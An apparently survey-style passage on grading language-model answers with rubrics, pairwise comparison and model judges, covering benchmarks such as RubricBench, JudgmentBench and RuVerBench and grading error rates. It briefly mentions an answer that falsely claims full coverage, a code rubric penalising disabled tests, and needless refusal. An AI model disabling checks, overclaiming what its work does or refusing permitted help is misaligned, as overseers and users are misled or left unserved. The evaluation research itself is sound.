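Developers can also use the verdicts on individual criteria to improve a model. *Autorubric* describes an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B reviewed ten scientific papers, and another model rewrote Llama's instructions based on the criteria it had failed. One revision raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.85, slightly above the 0.82 for an expert's instructions. With a different grader and new reviews, the score rose only from 0.58 to 0.74, below the 0.78 for the expert's version. The smaller gain could be due to the change of grader, the new reviews, or both.

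### Rubrics for three other tasks

The same steps lead to quite different rubrics for other tasks. These short sketches are also invented.

| Task | Gate | Criteria that add points | Faults that subtract points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research report on whether a town should switch its street lights to LEDs | None | Calculates the payback period from the town's own electricity price (+3); names the least certain cost estimate (+2); describes a town where savings fell short (+1) | Cites a source that doesn't support the claim (−3) |
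| A code change that stops a shop from charging tax twice | The evaluator's own tests pass | Adds a test that fails on the old code (+3); explains the cause of the double charge (+2) | Disables an existing test (−5); changes unrelated files (−2) |
| A reply to a user who asks which cleaning products to mix for the strongest effect | The reply recommends no mixture that gives off toxic gas | Warns against mixing bleach with ammonia (+5); suggests a safe product (+3); says what to do after breathing in fumes (+1) | Refuses to help without explaining the danger (−3) |

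A real rubric for a research report would be longer. *Xpertbench* uses 15 to 40 weighted criteria per task. *Autorubric* used ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research, as a test. ResearcherBench averages 14.3 criteria per question, with weights from 1 for a useful extra to 3 for a core finding. Two model graders disagreed on 27.9% of its criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. The higher disagreement about critical analysis is a reason to ask specifically for the least certain cost estimate instead of "a critical discussion of the evidence".

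For the code change, the tests check whether the program works, and the rubric covers what the tests can't measure. A script can also apply some of the rubric's criteria, for example by running the new test on the old code.

The rubric for the risky request has to discourage both dangerous help and needless refusal. With the gate alone, an assistant that refused every question about cleaning products would always pass, so the rubric also has positive criteria that reward useful answers.

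### Rubrics written by language models

All this takes time, so many evaluators ask a model to write the rubric. *RubricBench* tested this on pairs of answers where people had already chosen the better one. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Each judge chose between the answers without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with a human-written one. The table shows how often four of the seven judges agreed with the human choice.

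| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges scored 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human-written rubrics than with their own. Generating more rubrics didn't help. Gemini-3-Flash scored about 57% whether it used 4 or 32 of its own, where guessing would give 50%. With only two human-written criteria per task, it reached 75.4%.

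The models often misjudged what a good answer needed. One user asked for code to convert every possible SQL database query into the format used by the database MongoDB. The human rubric required the answer to say that this was unrealistic and to define which queries it would cover. The model's rubric required specific software libraries and a complete conversion, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every query. Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rewarded a calculation based on a guessed rate.

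The gap was largest on safety tasks. Judges using model-written rubrics were right on 25% to 39% of them, compared with 89% to 95% using human-written rubrics, which specified when the model should refuse.

The gap is probably larger on these difficult pairs than it would be in everyday use. But other evidence also suggests that a poor rubric can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite a result in which simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%.

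Models do better at naming general qualities. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) asked GPT-4o and four other models of its generation to suggest criteria for whole types of task, such as summarising news. Many of the criteria matched qualities that people had chosen, such as coherence and fluency. But a rubric writer rarely needs help thinking of those, and has more difficulty knowing what matters in a particular case.

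*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared rubrics written by physicians with rubrics written by Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. In one case, a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit asked what to do if there were complications. The physicians listed specific warning signs and penalised advice she couldn't follow, such as turning the baby's shoulders herself. The model's rubric was more general, with items such as "Lists specific red flags requiring emergency transfer".

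It also contained a serious error. All five of its negative criteria described good behaviour, such as "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", which carried −5 points. A grader applying them literally would subtract points for avoiding the fault. The positive criteria total 17 points and the negative ones −17, so a perfect answer would score zero. Similar mistakes elsewhere may help explain why answers averaged −0.035 on the model's rubrics and 0.366 on the physicians'.

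Showing physicians' rubrics for similar questions to the model raised the average to 0.408 and the rank correlation with scores from the physicians' rubrics from 0.426 to 0.545, but the new rubrics were more repetitive. In the childbirth case, one criterion gave 10 points for advising a transfer to a better-equipped facility, and another subtracted 10 for failing to stress it, so a single omission could lower the score by 20 points. The physicians' own rubric had a similar overlap.

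More elaborate methods have helped only a little. After two rounds of additions and removals, the rubrics in *Rubricon* reached an average rank correlation of 0.428 with expert rubrics on four benchmarks, compared with 0.393 for the best alternative. The correlation ranged from 0.385 on everyday consumer tasks to 0.516 on finance and law, where the model also received experts' reasoning about each task.

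*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested whether improving an answer's score on one rubric also improves its score on another, which a correlation doesn't show. It used 105 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written rubrics. Three models wrote new rubrics for these questions. GPT-5.6-Terra answered each question, then edited its answer as little as possible to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric. A grader checked how many expert criteria the edited answer met that the original had failed.

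The edits fixed 11% of those expert criteria when the rubrics came from Opus-5, and the gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero when the rubrics came from the two smaller models. But when GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answers to fail every model-written criterion, the edited answers also failed 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met before.

An answer changed to fail a whole rubric could be bad by any standard, so Skalnes and colleagues also changed answers to meet or fail one criterion at a time. Changing an answer to meet a model-written criterion it had failed left the expert score unchanged in 82% to 87% of cases, compared with 47% to 57% for changing it to fail one it had met. This is likely because both kinds of rubric include the obvious requirements, which a good answer already meets, but differ on the less obvious ones that it misses. The same pattern appeared with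 most other models' answers, but not with those of Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

A model-written rubric may therefore be good enough to detect when an update has made the airline's assistant worse, but it is a poor guide to improving an assistant that is already good. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve generated rubrics, which they say still takes far less time than writing them from scratch.

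Expert rubrics need testing too. Skalnes and colleagues found that HealthBench's expert rubrics scored a physician's answer above a deliberately bad one only about 60% of the time. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded one benchmark's chemistry tasks from their study because the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent about how precise a number had to be. Trying the rubrics on a few good and bad answers could have exposed both problems.

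## Which score follows the quality people want

It's easy to test whether a rubric or a holistic judge can spot a deliberately bad answer, because everyone agrees that the answer is bad. It's much harder to test whether either can tell a good answer from a slightly better one, because somebody first has to know which is better. In mathematics an answer key usually settles this, but there is no equivalent for a legal memo or a reply to a bereaved customer. Anyone who ranks two memos has to use criteria, an overall impression or a mix of the two, and these are the methods being tested.

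*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three substitutes for a neutral measure. One is agreement among raters, which shows that a score is reliable but not that it is valid.

Another is an external criterion, a fact outside the scoring that should correlate with quality. JudgeBench uses correctness in this way. In law, the outcome of a case is an imperfect criterion for the quality of a brief, because a strong brief can lose if the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic. A scoring method that predicted the winners might be measuring the facts of the case rather than the quality of the brief.

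Researchers can also deliberately create answers of different quality, then check whether a scoring method ranks them in the intended order. The correct order is known in advance, but only for the kind of quality the researchers chose to vary.

Many benchmark developers offer no evidence of this sort. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity, which means validity when the quality is abstract, such as reasoning. The reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as the use of real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most developers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested.

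In that collection, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the scoring and 17.1% used a model judge. The review stops before most of the current rubric benchmarks appeared, so it doesn't show whether their developers do any better.

### What studies of human marking found

Examiners have faced the same problem for much longer. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of ways to grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two figures. If r is the reliability of one rater, the average of k raters has a reliability of

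R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

For 17 raters at 0.58, that is 9.86 / 10.28, or 0.96. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share, and the same is true of panels of model judges. Nagl cites evidence that grades rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon.

Graders agree more when they have written criteria. In a German mock exam, grades for the same script spanned 5.25 points when graders had no point scheme and 2.94 points when a different group had one. According to Nagl, rubrics raise agreement most when they score the answer on separate criteria, apply to one task and come with examples or training. Even then, some graders are stricter than others, and graders interpret the same criterion differently.

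Yang and colleagues summarise education studies in which comparing essays in pairs was more reliable than marking them with a rubric, was easier for raters, and picked up qualities that are hard to specify in advance, such as persuasiveness. Other studies found high agreement with both methods. Rubrics have the advantage of getting raters to look at the same things.

### Lawyers compare answers and score them

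JudgmentBench tests the two methods on the same work. Its 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a collection of tasks that the legal AI company Harvey based on the work of large American law firms. One task is to revise a clause about who pays for certain losses so that it favours the client. Legal experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts reviewed it.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. The researchers told it to match six qualities to each answer's level: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and care with ambiguity. They wanted the differences to be realistic but not too obvious. In a check, GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one to the intermediate one in 67.

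Fifty-one lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience rated the answers. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or picked the better answer in each of the three pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Measure | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
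| Win rate (share of pairs in the intended order) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A pair counts as a win for a rubric if the answer from the higher level gets the higher score, and a tie counts as half a win. On both measures, the comparisons followed the intended order more closely and took less than half the time.

The gap in rank correlation looks far bigger than the gap in win rate, partly because a rank correlation over three levels can take only four values when there are no ties. The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of levels and d is how many places a level is from its intended position. With three levels, this reduces to 1 − Σd²/4.

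| Order that the method produces, best first | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Excellent, good, intermediate | 1 |
| Good, excellent, intermediate; or excellent, intermediate, good | 0.5 |
| Good, intermediate, excellent; or intermediate, excellent, good | −0.5 |
| Intermediate, good, excellent | −1 |

Swapping two neighbouring levels halves a task's score. The average would be about 0.908 if 24 or 25 of the 30 tasks were in the intended order and the rest each had one such swap.

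The correlation also pools the choices of many lawyers. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If every lawyer independently picks the intended answer 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 will pick it about 93% of the time. The actual results were close to this. The pooled comparisons put good above intermediate in 93% of tasks, excellent above good in 83%, and excellent above intermediate in 97%, while the pooled rubric scores did so in 60%, 53% and 57%. Benchmark designers who can pay 17 lawyers for every comparison can expect results similar to those of the pooled comparisons, but with a single lawyer they should expect about two correct choices in three.

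Adding raters would not necessarily fix the rubrics. Yang and colleagues point out that extra scores make the average more precise, but if the criteria don't reflect the intended differences, the average converges on the wrong order.

JudgmentBench's results look less favourable to comparison if the test is how often raters agree. When two lawyers judged the same pair of levels on the same task, they agreed only 55.3% of the time. If two lawyers chose independently and each had a 66.9% chance of picking the intended answer, they would agree 55.7% of the time, so the results show little sign of a shared view beyond a general lean towards the intended answer. However, the researchers had generated 50 versions of each answer and the lawyers usually saw different ones, so they might have agreed more about identical texts.

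### How much of the result is length

In 99.3% of the pairs, the higher-level answer was also longer. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. A mild preference for length would have been enough to produce much of the result. The lawyers didn't always pick the longer answer, though, or the higher-level answer would have won 99.3% of the time.

Yang and colleagues tested this by having 12 of the lawyers rejudge 300 of their earlier pairs. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent answer by about as many words as it had been shorter before. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent answer in 70.3% of these pairs, but preferred it in only 43.7% once the lengths were reversed.

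To estimate the contribution of length, the researchers assume that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L.

The original 20.3-point advantage over chance is the sum of L, the part associated with length, and Q, everything else. L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 for Q. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of that advantage. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 94%.

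At equal length, this model implies a win rate of 57.0%, not much higher than the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 57.0% comes from 12 lawyers and only from pairs that included an excellent answer. Rubric scores may also have gained from length, but nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Still, most of the apparent advantage of comparing answers may depend on cases where the better answer was also longer.

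A model that has to write twice as much may add useful analysis rather than padding, so the new versions may have been better than the old ones. If so, the lawyers were right to change their minds, and the model attributes a real difference in quality to length.

The most experienced lawyers followed the intended order least. Those with 4 to 7 years of practice picked the higher-level answer in about 74% of comparisons, and those with 20 years or more in about 56%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so this could be chance. Alternatively, senior lawyers may care less about length, or they may disagree with the researchers about what makes a memo excellent.

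### What the rubrics could detect

Harvey's experts wrote the rubrics to score work on these tasks, not to detect the differences that the researchers later introduced. Even so, 67 of the 84 criteria in five rubrics corresponded to one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. A rubric that mainly checks completeness will miss an improvement in how the work handles ambiguity.

When compared on a single positive criterion, excellent answers earned more points than intermediate ones 14.1% of the time, fewer points 10.5% of the time, and the same number the other 75.4% of the time. The same model wrote all the answers from the same documents, so most of them probably contained the same basic points.

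This finding could mean that the rubrics missed the depth and judgement that distinguish excellent legal work, as defenders of overall impressions would expect. It could also mean that the excellent answers were no better at what the experts thought a client needed, and that the extra pages added little. We can't use the intended order to tell which is right, because it comes from the instructions to Claude and not from any client.

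Nagl makes the related objection that the researchers raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, the kind of difference a rubric can detect. In a further test, Yang and colleagues mixed the levels, so an answer could be strong on depth and weak on precision. GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons (58% against 45%), but no lawyers took part in that test.

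The rubric scores were also only moderately reliable. On the few answers that more than one lawyer scored, agreement was 0.442. Training the raters or making the criteria more precise might have raised it.

### Model graders on the same legal work

The researchers repeated the experiment with eight language models as graders. All eight had a higher win rate when they compared answers than when they applied the rubric. The table gives the results for five of them alongside the lawyers'.

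| Grader | Win rate, pairwise comparison | Win rate, rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 followed the intended order much more closely than the lawyers did. It may be a better judge of legal writing than a practising lawyer, or it may just prefer long answers more consistently. There is some evidence that GPT-5.4-mini has such a preference. The researchers tried to predict each grader's choices from surface features such as word count, sentence length and number of headings. On a scale where 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, their predictions scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4.

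With the rubric, GPT-5.4 ranked answers worse than chance, and its average rank correlation with the intended order was −0.250. Deductions explain much of this. The average positive points it gave rose with the intended quality, from 9.4 for intermediate answers to 9.9 for good and 10.3 for excellent ones. But its average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the average totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, the share of tasks in which GPT-5.4 scored excellent answers above intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%.

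Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores, raising their figure for the same pair from 57% to 63%. This suggests that GPT-5.4 applied the negative criteria differently. Its deductions may still have been correct, since longer answers have more room for mistakes and irrelevant material. If so, the excellent answers were worse in a way that matters to clients. Anyone who uses a model to grade a rubric should check the model's penalties separately, because errors in them can cancel real differences in the positive points.

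### A medical result in favour of rubrics

In LiveMedBench, by contrast, rubric scores followed physicians' scores more closely than overall ratings did. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score answers to 50 of the benchmark's medical cases in two ways, by marking the rubric's criteria and by rating the answer's general quality. They then compared both with the average score from two physicians. The rubric scores correlated with the physicians' scores at 0.54 and the overall ratings at 0.26. With 50 cases, overall ratings unrelated to the physicians' scores would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.26 about 7% of the time.

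However, the physicians evaluated the answers against the same rubric criteria, and the study describes no separate scale for their overall opinion of an answer. This gave the rubric score a large advantage, because it used the same standard as the physicians and the other automatic score did not.

Graders' scores can agree without measuring how good an answer is. Suppose a rubric gives one point for every drug an answer names. Two physicians and a model could all count the drugs correctly, and their scores would correlate perfectly. A judge that correctly rated the quality of the advice would give scores that correlate poorly with theirs.

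The correlation of 0.54 is therefore better evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies the criteria than of whether the criteria capture good medical advice. Even for grading, it isn't especially high, since it accounts for only 29% of the variation in the physicians' scores. The sample is also small, and the 95% intervals overlap, running from about 0.31 to 0.71 for the rubric and from −0.02 to 0.50 for the overall rating.

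Yan and colleagues report one finding that depends less on the correlation. The holistic judge tended to give high scores and failed to penalise some critical errors, such as overlooking a reason why a treatment would be dangerous for the patient. The rubric grader gave those answers zero. Most doctors would want a score to reflect such mistakes, whichever rubric they used.

### Changing one thing at a time

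The legal and medical results conflict less than they seem to, because a grader can look at one answer or two, with or without a rubric, which makes four combinations.

| | One answer at a time | Two answers side by side |
|---|---|---|
| **Without a rubric** | LiveMedBench's overall ratings | JudgmentBench's comparisons |
| **With a rubric** | Rubric scores in both studies | Neither study |

Unlike LiveMedBench, which changed only the standard, JudgmentBench also changed the format. Its result could therefore come from the ease of comparing two answers rather than from any fault in written criteria.

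Nagl describes a study that used 205 student answers from four American law-school exams. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had a compressed version of the rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 with an open prompt. With the rubric, comparing answers in pairs did no better than grading them one at a time. The rubric and the reference grades came from the same professors, so this test also favours grading with the rubric.

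A fairer reference is a person's choice between two results. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) used 2,000 choices between sets of results from the search product Yuanbao. A model that scored both sets matched people's choices 68.7% of the time without a rubric and 79.3% with one. Removing the negative criteria lowered agreement by 6.5 percentage points, so penalties helped here, unlike in GPT-5.4's legal grading. The people were told to consider usefulness, authority and freshness, which the rubric may have covered too, so their choices weren't completely independent of it.

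People's choices aren't a perfect standard either. In *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for long survey articles, the rubric's content scores matched experts' pairwise verdicts less well than its outline or reference scores did. *SurveyLens* explains this by saying that headings and section titles partly swayed the experts. That is plausible, but it's also convenient for anyone defending the rubric.

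The clearest failure of a rubric in Nagl's survey comes from a Polish exam for a public-procurement appeals board. A model judge had the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, but still gave three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores from 8 to 37. A rule that fails any answer with such an error might have prevented this, though the study didn't test one.

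### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would measure several qualities by several methods, a design that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 and called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Suppose a holistic judge and a rubric grader both score memos for accuracy and clarity. If both methods work, the judge's accuracy scores should correlate more strongly with the rubric grader's accuracy scores than with the judge's own clarity scores. If they instead correlate at 0.3 with the rubric grader's accuracy scores and 0.8 with the judge's clarity scores, both of the judge's scores probably reflect a general impression of the memo.

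In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked which benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer and scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject (0.275 against 0.138). When the researchers classified formats only by whether they used a model judge, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and a shared subject no longer predicted similar rankings.

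This doesn't prove that model judges distort the scores. The judges graded free-form answers, which may require different abilities from multiple choice, and the benchmarks weren't designed to differ only in how they were scored. An experiment could vary the scoring method alone.

The test would need all four combinations in the table above, with the same graders and answers for each. Some answers should come from different models, so that they differ in natural ways. Others should vary quality and length separately, including short excellent answers and long mediocre ones. The rubric's writers should try it on sample answers and freeze it before the main test, so that a careless rubric can't explain a poor result.

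The hardest part is finding a reference that does not depend on any of the scoring methods. For legal memos, a second lawyer could advise a client using only the memo, and a panel with the full documents and plenty of time could then check the advice for mistakes. For the airline's assistant, someone could call the customer a week later and ask what her voucher is worth and when it expires. Both tests measure whether the answer served its purpose. They miss other things, such as whether the customer felt the airline had treated her decently, which the experiment should also record and report separately.

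The experiment would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true win rates of 60% and 55%, researchers would need about 1,530 independent judgements per method. JudgmentBench collected almost exactly that many and valued the lawyers' time at about $48,500. But judgements from the same lawyer or on the same task aren't fully independent, so a reliable test would need more judgements, and checking the advice would add to the cost. The experiment's results would apply only to answers from models that hadn't been trained against the rubric.

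## How accurately answers are graded, and at what cost

A rubric that captures the right quality still gives a wrong score if the grader misapplies it. Evaluators can get more accurate grading by using a stronger model, a separate call for each criterion, repeated votes or human experts. These cost money that could pay for more tasks or better criteria, so it helps to know how much harm grading errors do.

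### What grading errors do to a score

Suppose a model's answers truly meet a share p of the criteria. The grader gives false credit on a share a of the unmet criteria, and makes the opposite mistake, a false denial, on a share b of the met ones. The score then shows

observed share = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b).

If a grader wrongly credits 10% of unmet criteria (a = 0.10) and wrongly rejects 5% of met ones (b = 0.05), a weak model that meets 20% of the criteria appears to meet 27%, and a strong one that meets 90% appears to meet 86.5%. The weak model gains because it has more unmet criteria that the grader can wrongly credit. The gap shrinks from 70 points to 59.5, a factor of 1 − a − b, or 0.85.

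If the error rates are the same for every model, the ranking stays the same, and an evaluator who knows the rates can recover the true share as (observed share − a) / (1 − a − b), where a is the false-credit rate and b is the false-denial rate. If the rates differ, the ranking can change. Suppose model A meets 70% of the criteria and model B meets 66%, but the grader's false-credit rate is 10% for A and 25% for B because B writes more confidently. If the false-denial rate is 5% for both, A appears to meet 69.5% of the criteria and B 71.2%.

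Grading errors affect a single answer's score much more than an average over many answers. If a grader gets each criterion wrong 5% of the time, independently, it marks all 20 criteria correctly in 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of answers, so nearly two-thirds of perfect answers fail when a pass requires all 20. Over several hundred answers, random errors mostly cancel out, leaving the systematic shift in the formula.

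The same formula applies to the other two methods. The mathematics checkers described earlier accept few wrong answers but reject about 10% of correct ones, so a true score of 90% would be measured as about 81%. If a holistic judge picks the worse of two answers 10% of the time, a true win rate of 70% would be measured as 66%.

### How accurate model graders are

RuVerBench, the benchmark from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measures these errors in judging agents' work. Each of its 2,458 instances pairs one criterion with a research report or a coding agent's log. Two groups of people independently marked every criterion and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers settled the rest. They compared 18 models' judgments with the final labels.

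RuVerBench uses balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. This equals 1 − (a + b)/2, where a and b are the grader's two error rates, so doubling it and subtracting 1 gives the factor by which real gaps shrink. The table applies this to the coding results. The factors are approximate because RuVerBench averages balanced accuracy over several categories of criteria.

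| Grader | Research reports | Coding logs | How a true 10-point gap in coding appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% | 7.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% | 7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% | 7.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% | 4.3 points |
| People, before the final labels | 94.5% | 90.5% | 8.1 points |

The best models graded about as well as people, even though the comparison favours people because their own marks helped determine the final labels. Coding logs were harder to grade than reports for nearly every grader. The logs average 49,400 tokens (pieces of words), against 7,100 for the reports, and the evidence for one criterion may be spread across many steps.

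The researchers found two common grading mistakes. One is accepting partial evidence that a criterion is met. For example, one criterion required all the information in a report to date from 2019 to 2023, and Gemini accepted a report that stated this period but also used older information. The other mistake is adding a requirement to the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, rejected a correct description of a software filter because the answer didn't call the filter a necessary precaution.

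A grader's strictness also depended on the task. GPT-5.4 tended to be strict with coding logs and more lenient with research reports. An evaluator therefore has to measure GPT-5.4's error rates on the task in question, rather than use one pair of rates for every task.

That can be expensive. Labelling RuVerBench took about 500 hours, which the researchers valued at $24,500, or roughly $10 per criterion. To estimate a false-credit rate near 10% to within 5 percentage points, an evaluator needs about 138 unmet criteria. If strong answers fail only one criterion in ten, experts have to mark about 1,380 criteria to find that many, at a cost of $13,800. Adding answers with deliberate faults would reduce this cost a lot, although these may be easier to spot than natural faults.

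Graders do much worse on difficult criteria. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 3,486 instances in which they had to judge whether a model had followed its instructions. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.4% on the easy instances and 56.0% on the hard ones, where guessing gives 50%. At 56%, a true gap of 10 points between two models appears as a gap of 1.2 points. On the hard instances, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 55.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%.

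These figures are for unusually difficult criteria. Pan and colleagues had four models mark whole lists of criteria and kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. The four models then marked each of these criteria by itself, and the ones they agreed on went into the easy set. Two more models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the arguments over the rest, and the criteria on which those two agreed went into the hard set.

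The labels therefore come from models. Two people checked 160 of them and agreed with 85%, so a perfect grader might score well below 100%. o3 had the top score on the hard set, 84.8%, but it had helped to decide the labels, so its score is weak evidence that it is the best grader.

### Paying for more calls

The cheapest way to apply a rubric is to give the grader every criterion in one call and ask only for verdicts. Asking it to explain each verdict before giving it costs more, as does sending each criterion in a separate call. Pan and colleagues tested all four combinations on a sample of their data, and the table shows the balanced accuracy of each.

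| What the grader receives and returns | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, verdicts only | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| Whole list, reasons first | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One criterion per call, verdict only | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One criterion per call, reasons first | 82.2% | 77.4% |

Explaining the verdicts added 7 to 9 points, and marking each criterion in a separate call added 7 to 12. But Pan and colleagues chose their data in a way that favours separate calls. They kept only criteria that had caused disagreement when models marked whole lists, and they based the easy labels on verdicts from separate calls. Separate calls probably help less on ordinary criteria.

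RuVerBench doesn't have this problem, and its results suggest that the benefit of grading each criterion in a separate call depends on the length of the material. With research reports, putting several criteria in one call changed accuracy by a few points in either direction. With coding logs, GLM-5.1's accuracy fell by 4.9 points with two criteria per call and by 35.4 with five. The five other models tested also became less accurate with four or five criteria per call, often by more than 10 points.

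Pan and colleagues also found that the cheap method made scores depend more on the choice of grader. When three models graded the same answers from whole lists without giving reasons, GPT-4o scored the answers at 80% and GPT-5.1 at 55%. With separate calls and reasons, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. That is still a wide range, so two laboratories that use different graders shouldn't compare their scores directly.

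Repeating the same grading call and taking the majority verdict helps only if the grader is usually right. If it marks a criterion correctly 90% of the time, three votes give the right verdict 97% of the time. If it is right only 30% of the time, three votes lower that to 22% and nine votes to 10%.

Both effects appeared in RuVerBench. GPT-OSS-120B was usually right on about 80% of the coding criteria, and voting raised its accuracy on those to nearly 100%. It was usually wrong on the other 20%, and nine votes removed the few correct verdicts it had given on them. Its overall score rose by 0.6 points with three votes and fell by 3.6 with nine. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 4.3 points with five votes. RuVerBench suggests starting with three to five votes, since most of the benefit comes from the first few.

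Changing the prompt costs almost nothing, but the effect is hard to predict. An instruction to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding logs by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These tests of prompts, batches and votes used a fifth of RuVerBench, and that fifth probably included only about 29 unmet coding criteria. Changing the verdict on one of them could move a score by nearly two points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

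GPT-4o was right only 61.3% of the time when grading the order in which things should appear, and all four models that Pan and colleagues examined had trouble with the structure of a text. A script can check many of these requirements exactly, at almost no cost, without a model.

### Cheaper graders and shared mistakes

A decision model is a cheaper kind of grader that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two of them, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three of the cheaper language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five graded the same 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion, and the researchers checked the verdicts against human labels.

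The table shows accuracy on three of the nine groups of data, and costs and times for the whole set when the language models mark one criterion per call. The language models' costs are calculated from the published multiples of Jev's cost.

| Grader | Cost | Time | Chemistry answers | Medical chatbot replies | Learners' essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.06 | 29 seconds | 81.0% | 77.1% | 13.4% |
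| GPT-5.6 Luna | about $1.80 | 14 minutes | 77.8% | 70.4% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about $4.20 | 105 minutes | 79.2% | 76.4% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about $20 | 16 minutes | 76.1% | 79.6% | 29.8% |

Jev did about as well as models that cost 29 to 325 times as much on criteria marked as met or not met, as in the chemistry and medical columns. The essay criteria have ordered levels, and the four graders rarely chose the level in the human label. The Decider reached 47.1% agreement, close to the 51.4% between the human raters.

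The language models also marked whole rubrics in one call. The cheapest then cost about $1, compared with $1.80 for Luna, the cheapest with a separate call for each criterion. For Luna, separate calls therefore cost at most about 1.8 times as much, although they multiply the number of requests by the number of criteria. The difference is probably this small because each call has to repeat the answer, and most of the answers were short.

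Longer rubrics can also slow grading. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026), a paper from the company CobuildX, describes a grader that processes the rubric once and stores the result. It took about 28 milliseconds per verdict, even with level descriptions of 3,000 tokens each. An ordinary grader built on Qwen3-8B took 32 milliseconds with very short descriptions and 516 milliseconds with the 3,000-token ones. But RubriX was 14.1 points less accurate than Jev on pass/fail items from JudgmentBench's legal rubrics.

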